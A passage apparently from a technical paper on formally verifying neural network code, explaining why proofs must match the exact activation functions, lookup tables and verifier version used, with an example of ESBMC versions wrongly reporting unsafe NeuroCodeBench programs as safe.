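The comparisons in the last column take little compute for activations with a single input. A replaced matrix-multiplication kernel has far too many possible inputs for such a test, so the user has to show that the new kernel performs the same operations in the same order as the original, or repeat the proof.

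A proof that used GNU libc's older tanhf code doesn't cover a program that loads the correctly rounded replacement. Linking the version used in the proof into the program avoids this mismatch. So does a proof that assumes only an error bound that both versions meet, though it must tolerate a larger error. For lookup tables, a format such as TOSA makes it simple to record which table the proof used, since the compiled graph normally contains the entries.

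The record should also include the verifier's version. On NeuroCodeBench 2.0, ESBMC's 2022 and 2023 versions reported 234 and 210 unsafe programs as safe because one of its proof methods was implemented incorrectly. The developers discovered the error only after the first version of the benchmark appeared. Anyone who relied on that method would have had to repeat their proofs, even if nothing on the device had changed.
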